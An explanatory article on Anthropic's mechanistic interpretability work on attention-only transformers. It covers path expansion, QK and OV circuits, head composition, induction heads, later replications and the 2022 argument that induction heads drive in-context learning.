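# Anthropic's "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" and the induction heads papers

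## The 2021 framework: a transformer written as a sum of separate paths

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying its weights. Much of its vocabulary for language models comes from two papers by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed how to rewrite a small transformer as a sum of terms that can be examined one at a time. They used this method to find a circuit they named the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. In the second paper, from March 2022, Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads may account for most of a language model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

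The 2021 project, which Chris Olah led, followed the example of earlier work on vision. In the Distill Circuits thread, a series of articles that began with *Zoom In* (2020), researchers had tried to reverse-engineer an image classifier called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Elhage and colleagues wanted to do the same for transformers for safety reasons. Developers and users still discover new capabilities in large models, including harmful ones, years after training ends. If researchers could reverse-engineer a model's weights, much as programmers can sometimes recover readable source code from a compiled program, they might explain known safety problems, find unknown ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes its steps towards this goal as "very preliminary". It studies models with at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96.

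### What a transformer computes, and what the authors left out

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in these models), and at each position it predicts the next token. A decoder-only transformer does this using only the current token and the earlier ones. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the paper's typical toy model. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to each position separately. Finally, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

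Leaving out the MLP layers was by far the biggest simplification. The researchers had made little progress on those layers, so they trained attention-only models. The paper omits biases, the constants that layers add, only from its equations, since one can always fold a bias into the weights by giving every vector an extra coordinate equal to one.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the vector at each position before each layer, divides by the standard deviation and rescales. The neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the subtraction and rescaling, but not the division, because the divisor changes with the text. The toy models had layer normalisation, but the equations ignore it because, the paper argues, the division only changes how much weight each term in the sum gets.

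In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error that this shortcut introduces in GPT-2 Small. They calculated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, first exactly, by subtracting the head's output from the final vector, and then with the divisor held fixed, as is usual in this kind of work. The two results differed by about 49% of the average true effect. The team also removed layer normalisation from all four GPT-2 models, one block at a time with further training in between. The discrepancy in GPT-2 Small then fell to zero, and the loss (the measure of prediction error) of the largest model rose by only about 0.03. Models seem to hardly need normalisation to predict well, but applying the 2021 sums to an ordinary model is likely to produce sizeable errors in the effects attributed to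 single heads.

### The residual stream

The model keeps a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, then multiplies its result by another matrix and adds it to the stream.

Because these steps are linear, a single matrix can describe the direct connection between any two layers. Suppose an early layer computes $a$ and adds $W_{\text{out}}\,a$ to the stream, and a later layer begins by multiplying the stream by $W_{\text{in}}$. Part of the later layer's input is then $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}\,a$, however many layers are in between. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ "virtual weights". If it is close to zero, the later layer picks up almost nothing from the earlier one. This can easily happen because a 64-dimensional head uses only a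 small part of a 768-dimensional stream.

It also follows that no single coordinate of the stream should have a particular meaning. Rotating the stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, changes the numbers but not the function the model computes. *A Mathematical Framework* therefore describes the stream as having no privileged basis. Trained models turned out to have one, however. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a 200-million-parameter transformer and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values. If the directions were arbitrary, those values would have been spread across the coordinates. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, as the algebra predicts, so something in training must single out these coordinates. The paper ruled out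 layer normalisation and rounding errors, and tentatively attributed the effect to the Adam optimiser, which rescales its updates one parameter at a time.

### Two circuits in each head

An attention head has four weight matrices. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ it computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$, each 64 numbers long. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, and a softmax over all positions up to $i$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix $W_O$:

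$$h(x)_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_V x_j = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

$W_O$ can move inside the sum because matrix multiplication is linear. So $W_O$ and $W_V$ only ever act together, as $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The scores behave in the same way:

$$(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\,(W_Q^T W_K)\,x_j$$

and here the product that matters is $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. Queries, keys and values drop out as separate objects. The QK circuit decides which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit decides what an attended token does to the head's output. No sensible programmer would run a model this way, as the products are far larger than their factors, but for reading a model it is the better form.

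Standard descriptions also make it hard to see that the heads are independent. They describe a layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives exactly the same output.

### Multiplying out the layers

Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, calls the paper, which Nanda co-wrote, "very long and dense and at times confusing". It states its central equation in tensor products, but ordinary indices carry the same content. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$ as a vector with a one in that token's slot and zeros elsewhere, so that $W_E t_i$ is its embedding. With one attention layer, the logits at position $i$ are

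$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\;W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\,t_j$$

This step is called path expansion. Each term is a path from an input token to the output. One path runs directly along the residual stream, and each of the others starts at some position $j$ and passes through some head $h$.

The right-hand side is not quite linear in the tokens, because the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ depend on the tokens through the softmax. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with the attention weights frozen at those values, regardless of the new attention scores. Each $A^h_{ij}$ is then a constant, each term is a fixed matrix times a token vector, and the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The simplified model's only nonlinearity is therefore in how it computes the attention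 weights.

Linearity is much less useful outside such models. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, considers a researcher who adds a vector to the stream midway through an ordinary transformer. Every later MLP layer and normalisation step is nonlinear, so the change at the end is neither the added vector nor any simple function of it. The note argues that the stream is merely additive, and that the activations of any layered network can be written as a sum in that sense. This objection is correct for real models, but it doesn't apply to the equation above, which contains no MLP layers or normalisation.

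### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

Without any attention layer, only $W_U W_E\,t_i$ remains. The model's predictions then depend only on the current token, so at best they approximate bigram statistics, the log-probability of each next token given the current one. Larger models keep this term as a direct path, where it seems to cover pairings that no general rule predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

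A one-layer model adds two tables for each head, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entries of $W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E$ give the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The entries of $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ give the change in each possible next token's logit when the head attends to a given earlier token. Together, the tables yield rules of the form "if the current token is B and A came earlier, raise the score of C". "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls this pattern, A … B C, a skip-trigram.

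Searching the tables for large entries turned up rules like "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. But most of the rules were for copying. The head raises the logit of the token it attends to, and it attends mainly from places where that token could plausibly come next. Some heads can copy a word even when its second appearance is split into different tokens. The name "Ralph" with a space before it is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Certain heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

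The split into two tables also produces mistakes, and the authors worked out why. A head's contribution to a skip-trigram is a product: the attention from the current token to the earlier one, times the OV entry from the earlier token to the next one. No factor involves the current and the next token together. Take a head that helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and suppose it puts attention 0.6 on "keep" from "in" and 0.5 from "at", with OV entries of 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". Its contributions to the logits are then:

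| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| "at" | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The head promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" along with the correct phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and after "at" it even favours "mind" over "bay". No other choice of positive numbers helps, because the ratio between the columns is always the same in both rows. A second head fixes this, because one head can then attend from "in" and promote "mind" while the other attends from "at" and promotes "bay". But *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that when more skip-trigrams share an earlier token than there are heads, the model cannot give each its own head and may have to spread them over several heads at once. The bigram term can also offset some of the error by making "bay" less likely after "in" in every context. Elhage and colleagues often saw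 such errors but did not measure how much they reduce prediction accuracy, so the importance of this "bug" is unknown.

### Testing a head for copying

Nobody can check billions of entries by eye, so the authors looked for a single number that would tell whether a head copies. Let $M = W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ that the matrix merely rescales, $Mv = \lambda v$. When the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones besides. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes the summary score as

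$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

which is 1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is positive and near 0 for a random matrix. It is cheap to compute, too: $AB$ and $BA$ share their nonzero eigenvalues, so a 64-by-64 matrix does the work of one with 50,000 rows.

By this test 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy, and reading the tables directly gave the authors the same impression. They warned, though, that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. A two-token example shows why:

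$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, a perfect score, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal, which holds each token's effect on itself. A high score therefore means that tokens promote themselves on average. That is decent evidence for a claim about 10 out of 12 heads, and the evidence is stronger because the diagonals themselves leaned strongly positive.

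### Is the one-layer model "fully understood"?

Elhage and colleagues raised this question themselves and answered that they understood the model the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. In their words, "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery", but the model contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind. One head's expanded OV matrix alone has about 2.5 billion entries.

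Those entries are far from independent. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), which works with the same one-layer equation, notes that the rank of the expanded OV matrix cannot exceed the head's inner dimension. With 64 dimensions, about 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion entries. The 2021 paper expressed the hope that the right matrix decomposition would shrink this to something readable, and researchers are still looking for one. Later work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a penalty that favours giving each independent skip-trigram a small head of its own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention weights into parts that can cross the boundaries between heads. The paper says its work has "barely scratched the surface" of the attention computations in even a small model.

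The comparison with a regression is also a little too generous, because attention weights sum to one and tokens therefore compete for them. Suppose a head gives "keep" a score of 5 and some other token a score of 10, and that attending to the other token has no effect on any logit. When that token appears in the text, the attention on "keep" drops below 1% and the boost to "mind" nearly disappears. A skip-trigram cannot express the condition "unless that token is present". With two such heads, a one-layer model can compute the exclusive-or of two earlier tokens, which no sum of separate skip-trigram effects can do. The 2021 paper mentions in a footnote that attention depends on all the earlier tokens, but does not develop the point.

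Adhikari trained a model in which this competition seems to matter. The task is to read a sequence like "John Mary John" and name the person who appears once. A one-layer attention-only model with a single head gave each of the two names about half the probability. With two heads it was always right. One head promoted both names, and the other promoted the unrepeated name at the expense of the repeated one. Adhikari describes the task as beyond skip-trigrams, which is true only if the rules ignore position. Because the names are always in the same positions, rules that use position can solve it by adding a point for each of the first two names and subtracting a point for the third. The second head's attention is stronger evidence of competition, because it shifts towards whichever name is not repeated. In a single layer the score of one name cannot depend on the others, so only competition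 within the softmax can produce that shift.

So the equation is exact for the simplified model, but someone who reads its tables one entry at a time can still mispredict what the model does.

### Where the algebra came from

The authors claimed little novelty for the mathematics. The most striking precedent they name is Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, who had derived the same sum over paths nine months earlier, for any number of layers $L$. Leaving out biases, it reads

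$$X^L = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \left(P_{h_L}\cdots P_{h_1}\right) X \left(W_{h_1}\cdots W_{h_L}\right)$$

where $X$ holds the input vectors and each $h_l$ is either a head in layer $l$ or a zero, for a path that skips the layer. The matrices $P$ are attention patterns and depend on the input; the matrices $W$ are products of weights and do not. This is the division between QK and OV circuits in other letters.

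Dong and colleagues used the sum of paths to prove that attention layers alone, without MLP layers or the connections that let a path skip a layer, make the vectors at all positions converge rapidly to the same vector as depth grows. They suspected that short paths prevent this in real transformers. Elhage and colleagues began interpreting the individual terms of the same sum. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 terms. Adding a second layer of 12 heads raises the number to 169, of which 144 run through two heads. The second layer's attention patterns also depend on what the first layer added to the residual stream.

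## Two layers: how attention heads combine into an induction head

A head in the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the first layer's heads. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds, according to which of the three the earlier output changes. With $h_1$ for the earlier head and $h_2$ for the later one, they are:

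| Kind | What the earlier head's output changes | Matrix connecting the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's queries | $(W^{h_2}_{QK})^T\,W^{h_1}_{OV}$ |
| K-composition | the later head's keys | $W^{h_2}_{QK}\,W^{h_1}_{OV}$ |
| V-composition | the later head's values | $W^{h_2}_{OV}\,W^{h_1}_{OV}$ |

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition leaves the attention alone and changes what information the head moves.

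The 2021 paper uses a composition score to measure how strongly two heads are connected. The score is the Frobenius norm of the connecting matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the product of the norms of the two matrices that are multiplied to form it. Unrelated heads still score above zero. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that the expected square of the score for randomly oriented heads is one divided by the width of the residual stream, which gives a chance level of about 0.036 in a 768-dimensional stream.

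### Why one layer cannot do induction

After the sequence A B C A, a model that continues repeated patterns should predict B, because B followed the earlier A. A one-layer model cannot do this in general. The attention score that a head gives a position depends only on the current token and the token at that position, so B gets the same score whether it follows A or another token.

The right prediction is B after A B C A, and C after A C B A. Without position information, a one-layer model computes the same scores and the same logits for both sequences, because they contain the same tokens and end in the same one. Position information lets a head prefer a certain distance, such as one token back, but this doesn't solve the problem because the earlier A can be any distance away.

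The one-layer model's copying heads work around this only by using statistics about which tokens usually follow A. A head that could use information about which token followed A earlier in the text would not need those statistics.

### The circuit on four tokens

Two attention heads in successive layers are enough for induction. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the token just before it, and its OV circuit adds a vector encoding that token to the residual stream. If the text begins with A B, position 2 then encodes both its own token, B, and the token before it, A.

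The induction head in the second layer computes its keys from the part of the stream that encodes the preceding token. Its query at the last position encodes the current token, A, and this query matches the key at position 2. Suppose the match scores 5 and everything else scores 0:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, as encoded in the key | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
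| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The softmax gives position 2 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3) \approx 0.98$. The head's OV circuit copies the attended token, so attending to B raises the logit of B. The attended token's identity determines the head's output but doesn't affect the match, which is possible only because the QK and OV circuits are separate.

In the algebra, the match is one term of the induction head's attention score. Both vectors in the score $x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j$ are now sums of 13 parts, the token's embedding and the outputs of 12 first-layer heads, so multiplying out gives 169 terms. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one token back, the term that matters is

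$$t_i^T\left(W_E^T\,W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\,W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\,W_E\right)t_{j-1}$$

When the diagonal entries of the matrix in brackets are large, the score is high wherever the token before position $j$ matches the current token. This is K-composition, because the previous-token head's output enters the score through the key.

A score of 5 is enough for four tokens, but in the toy models' full context of 2,048 tokens it would give the matching position only about 7% of the attention. Getting back to 98% would take a score of about 11.5. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads attend to a special marker at the start and have little effect on the prediction.

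### The evidence from the two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues found heads of this kind in a two-layer attention-only model, where the heads helped to complete names such as "Dursley" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Because a familiar passage is weak evidence, they also tested the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help there, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier copy.

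The weights are consistent with this behaviour. By the eigenvalue test, all the induction heads have strongly positive OV circuits, which indicates copying, and strongly positive K-composition terms, which indicates matching of identical tokens. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" considers whether this evidence is circular, since the heads were chosen for their large K-composition. But a large connecting matrix could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and nothing in the selection favoured copying OV circuits.

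One diagram in the paper turned out to be wrong. It showed the composition scores for every pair of heads, and seemed to show that the only composition worth mentioning was K-composition with a single first-layer head. The team later published a correction. To save time, their software had reordered the matrices in a product, which is safe for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, let

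$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

All the eigenvalues of $AB$ and $BA$ are zero, but $AB$ has norm 0 and $BA$ has norm 1. The quantity the software actually computed responded strongly to a previous-token head feeding an induction head and filtered out most other composition.

In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore no longer appears to contain one simple circuit and almost nothing else. The bug affected no other result, so the random-token test and the eigenvalues are still valid.

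### How much the simple account explains

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reported a replication in other two-layer attention-only models. Ablating a head increases the model's loss. The Redwood researchers instead replaced the head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of that increase this avoided. For the previous-token head, perfect previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the start of the text and to exact matches of the current token avoided about 65%. Extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row avoided another 10%.

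Redwood Research then tested the circuit more strictly, using the method from *Causal Scrubbing*. The method assumes that any explanation of a model implies that some of its internal values don't matter. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before when those values are replaced with ones computed from a different text. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this test to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and two induction heads, at tokens where induction tends to be useful. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with outputs from an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are the shares of this gap that each explanation recovered.

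The simple account says that the induction heads' queries and values come only from token embeddings, and their keys only from the previous-token head. The researchers tested each part separately and then all of them together, and went on to refine the account:

| What the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
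| Also the typical effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three "same-token" heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but in queries the three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

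The queries did worst, even though a query only has to encode the current token, because many first-layer heads attend partly to that token and so change its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads' weights are adapted to the changed version. Three of the first-layer heads attend to all copies of the current token, which has almost the same effect as attending to the current one. The exceptions in the last row are cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually, for instance after "a" or around quotation marks.

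These results are consistent with the 99% in Scherlis's replication. That experiment replaced only the pattern of the previous-token head and left all other inputs to the induction heads in place, whereas causal scrubbing removed those other inputs. Together, the results suggest that the previous-token head does what the 2021 paper describes, but that the induction heads also depend on much else in the first layer. The use of the last three tokens also fits the corrected diagram. The 89% overstates how complete even the refined account is, because the recovered share falls when the test covers all tokens.

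### Induction in GPT-2

A second way to build an induction head uses Q-composition, in which an earlier head's output enters through a later head's query. In models that add position embeddings to the residual stream, a head can attend from the last A in A B C A to the first A and copy its position, 1, into the stream at the last position. A later head then shifts this by one in its query and attends to position 2, which holds B. The 2021 toy models could not do this because they add position information only while computing queries and keys. Anthropic researchers have since seen evidence of it in GPT-2.

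GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, also contains the standard circuit. Wang computed composition scores for every pair of its heads. Five heads behave as induction heads, and for all five, the earlier head with the highest K-composition score was the same previous-token head.

Wang also tested how much of the model's copying depends on these five heads. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much lower the loss was on the repeat. Fixing the five heads' outputs at their average values removed 60.8% of this gain. Wang had also identified a group of 30 heads, including these five, from the weights alone. Fixing the outputs of all 30 in the same way removed 94.7% of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of 30 heads. Most of the other 25 heads have little effect individually, so they seem to act as backups or supporting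 parts. Listing the heads that look like induction heads therefore doesn't fully describe the circuit in a model of this size.

### Virtual attention heads

K- and Q-composition are enough for induction. V-composition produces something different, the 144 two-head paths from input to output. With attention patterns held fixed, the path through $h_1$ and then $h_2$ adds

$$\sum_{j\le i}\left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right)_{ij}\;W_U\left(W^{h_2}_{OV}\,W^{h_1}_{OV}\right)W_E\,t_j$$

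to the logits at position $i$. This has the same form as the term for a single head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$, so the 2021 paper calls the pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. The authors often saw previous-token heads but none that attended two back, and suggested that virtual heads might already be doing that job.

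Virtual heads are interesting partly because there are so many of them. Two layers of 12 heads contain 24 ordinary heads and 144 virtual ones, and GPT-2 Small has 144 ordinary heads and 9,504 virtual ones made from two heads each. Virtual heads could also suit small tasks that don't need a whole head with 64 dimensions, such as carrying forward whether a text is in the past tense.

Even if each virtual head is negligible, all 144 together might matter. Elhage and colleagues could not simply switch them off, since a virtual head exists only in the expanded equation. They got around this by running the model several times:

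1. Run the model normally and record all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns imposed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path from token to logits remains.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. The saved outputs came from heads that received nothing but token embeddings, so the logits now include every single-head path but no virtual heads.
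4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3. This brings in the two-head paths, which in a two-layer model restores the full computation.

The drop in loss between steps 3 and 4 is the virtual heads' combined contribution, which was small. Most of the benefit came from individual heads in the second layer. The attention patterns are fixed throughout, so the induction heads keep attending to the right places, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of Q- or K-composition. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" predicts that virtual heads will matter more in larger models.

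Later evidence on this is mixed. Wang found that V-composition is mostly weaker than chance in all seven models tested, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, 65% of head pairs scored clearly below chance for V-composition and 25% clearly above, whereas for K-composition 34% were below and 55% above. Training seems to weaken V-composition between most pairs of heads, and Wang leaves open why. Still, the 25% above chance amounts to nearly 2,400 pairs, and weights show only which connections are possible, not which ones a model uses.

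At least one known circuit does use them. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Alice". Some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, and "inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from copying "Bob". *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traced the contributions to these predictions backwards on 100 prompts. The sources of the inhibition heads' values included duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, in 95% of tracings, and induction heads in 96%. *Talking Heads* (2024) had already used the link from duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads as its example of V-composition.

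The virtual heads in this circuit act by changing the queries of later heads. The 2021 ablation holds all attention patterns fixed, so it would miss this effect. That made no difference in a two-layer model, which has no third layer for a virtual head to influence. In deeper models, the same procedure could give a small result even if virtual heads were important.

### The missing two-thirds

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the main limit of their approach is that it leaves out MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads interact with these layers, so even the remaining third cannot be fully understood from attention alone. Since then, progress has come mainly from studying learned "features" instead of neurons, which rarely have one clear meaning. Features are directions in a model's internal vectors, and only a few are active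 at a time. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, using networks called sparse autoencoders. Transcoders, a related method, replace an MLP layer with features and let researchers trace how one feature leads to another. But Anthropic's first graphs of these connections held attention patterns fixed, as the 2021 paper had done, so they could not show why a head attended where it did.

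In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by writing the vectors at both positions as sums of features and multiplying out the attention score, much as the 2021 paper had done with heads. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". One set of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name, and another set attends from the second "Aunt" to tokens marked this way. This is the same two-step circuit, but it matches on a category as well as on exact tokens. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The method explains individual scores but not yet how the softmax weighs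 positions against one another, which the researchers still have to examine by hand.

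## The 2022 argument that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning means getting better at prediction, or at a task, from the text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might perform most of it in transformers of any size. In large models, this would require "fuzzy" induction heads, which would look for an earlier token that only resembles the current one and raise the probability of a token similar to the one that followed it.

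"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls its evidence "preliminary and indirect". The researchers could not work out the circuit from the weights of large models, as the 2021 paper had done for a two-layer model, mainly because of the MLP layers. Instead, they observed many models during training and studied the effects of changing the architecture and removing attention heads.

### Defining induction heads and in-context learning

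The 2021 paper had been vague about what counts as an induction head. The 2022 paper defines it purely by behaviour. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head does two things:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

To score prefix matching, the researchers repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured the average share of a head's attention that went to the correct tokens. As in the 2021 test, they used random tokens to rule out help from ordinary word statistics. The copying score compares how much a head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises the logits of other tokens, and runs from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures based on eigenvalues.

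This definition works for any transformer. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used it to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. But the definition does not specify how a head produces the behaviour, so finding induction heads in a large model does not show that they use the circuit from the two-layer model.

"In-context learning" also has two meanings. Most researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task such as translation from a few worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead followed *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which had measured how prediction improves from one position in a text to the next. They preferred this because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and accepted that it doesn't isolate any particular ability. Their measure compares the average loss at the 50th and 500th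 tokens:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The 2022 paper sometimes subtracts in the opposite order. The name and sign used here come from Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which found that this measure and few-shot accuracy capture very different things.

A model's loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A loss 0.4 nats lower at position 500 than at position 50 therefore means the correct token's probability is typically about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as high at position 500.

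### The phase change

The study covers 34 models, each trained once. Most are small, with one to six layers, and half of these have no MLP layers. The researchers trained one set of small models on a mixture of web pages, books and code, and another on books alone. Six "full-scale" models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers used the remaining few to test a change to the architecture. The small models in the main set have 200 snapshots each, taken at regular intervals during training, but the full-scale models have only 14 or 15.

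In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rises abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stays there. The rise happens between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion according to the paper's details on the small models). Induction heads appear in the same window, and the loss curve has a small bump, the only place in training where it doesn't flatten steadily. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change, and it doesn't occur in one-layer models.

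"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared a model's predictions before and after this window, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book, to see what the model had learned. Most of the differences involved repetition. The model became much better at predicting "leys", the last of the four tokens in " The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting " Potter" in the first " Mrs Potter", because " Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of " Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. An induction head would cause both the improvement and the mistake.

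"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also considers outside causes for the phase change. It reports that no scheduled change in the training settings seems to coincide with it, and that models trained on books alone went through it too. The first claim is not quite right for the small models, whose learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. But one-layer models trained on the same schedule had no phase change, so the schedule alone can't explain it.

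The timing evidence is much weaker for the large models. Each snapshot came after twice as many training steps as the one before, so only about one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Two changes at somewhat different times within that window would look simultaneous.

Later work has confirmed that the two changes happen together, though not always at the same point in training. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied Pythia, a family of public models with many snapshots saved early in training. The token-loss difference rose most steeply between 1 and 2 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. In their own much smaller training runs, a two-layer model pulled ahead of a one-layer model between 32 and 64 million tokens, again as induction heads formed.

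Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a rule for the timing. If a model sees $B$ stretches of text in each update to its weights, and each is $C$ tokens long, induction heads form after about

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference up to 7 billion parameters. The 2022 window therefore depends on Anthropic's training settings, and it is no surprise that models of very different sizes went through the phase change together.

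Olsson and colleagues thought the phase change mattered for safety because dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly, leaving developers little warning. The phase change let them study a sudden change in behaviour closely, in small models and with a known circuit.

### Smeared keys

Two things that happen together may share a cause, so the researchers next tried to move one of them. An ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer because its keys must contain information about the preceding token. The researchers built this into the architecture by mixing each key with the one before it:

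$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

Here each head $h$ learns the number $\alpha^h$ in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is near 0, the key at each position is almost entirely that of the preceding token. In the sequence A B C A, the final A then matches the key at position 2, so the head attends to B without needing a previous-token head.

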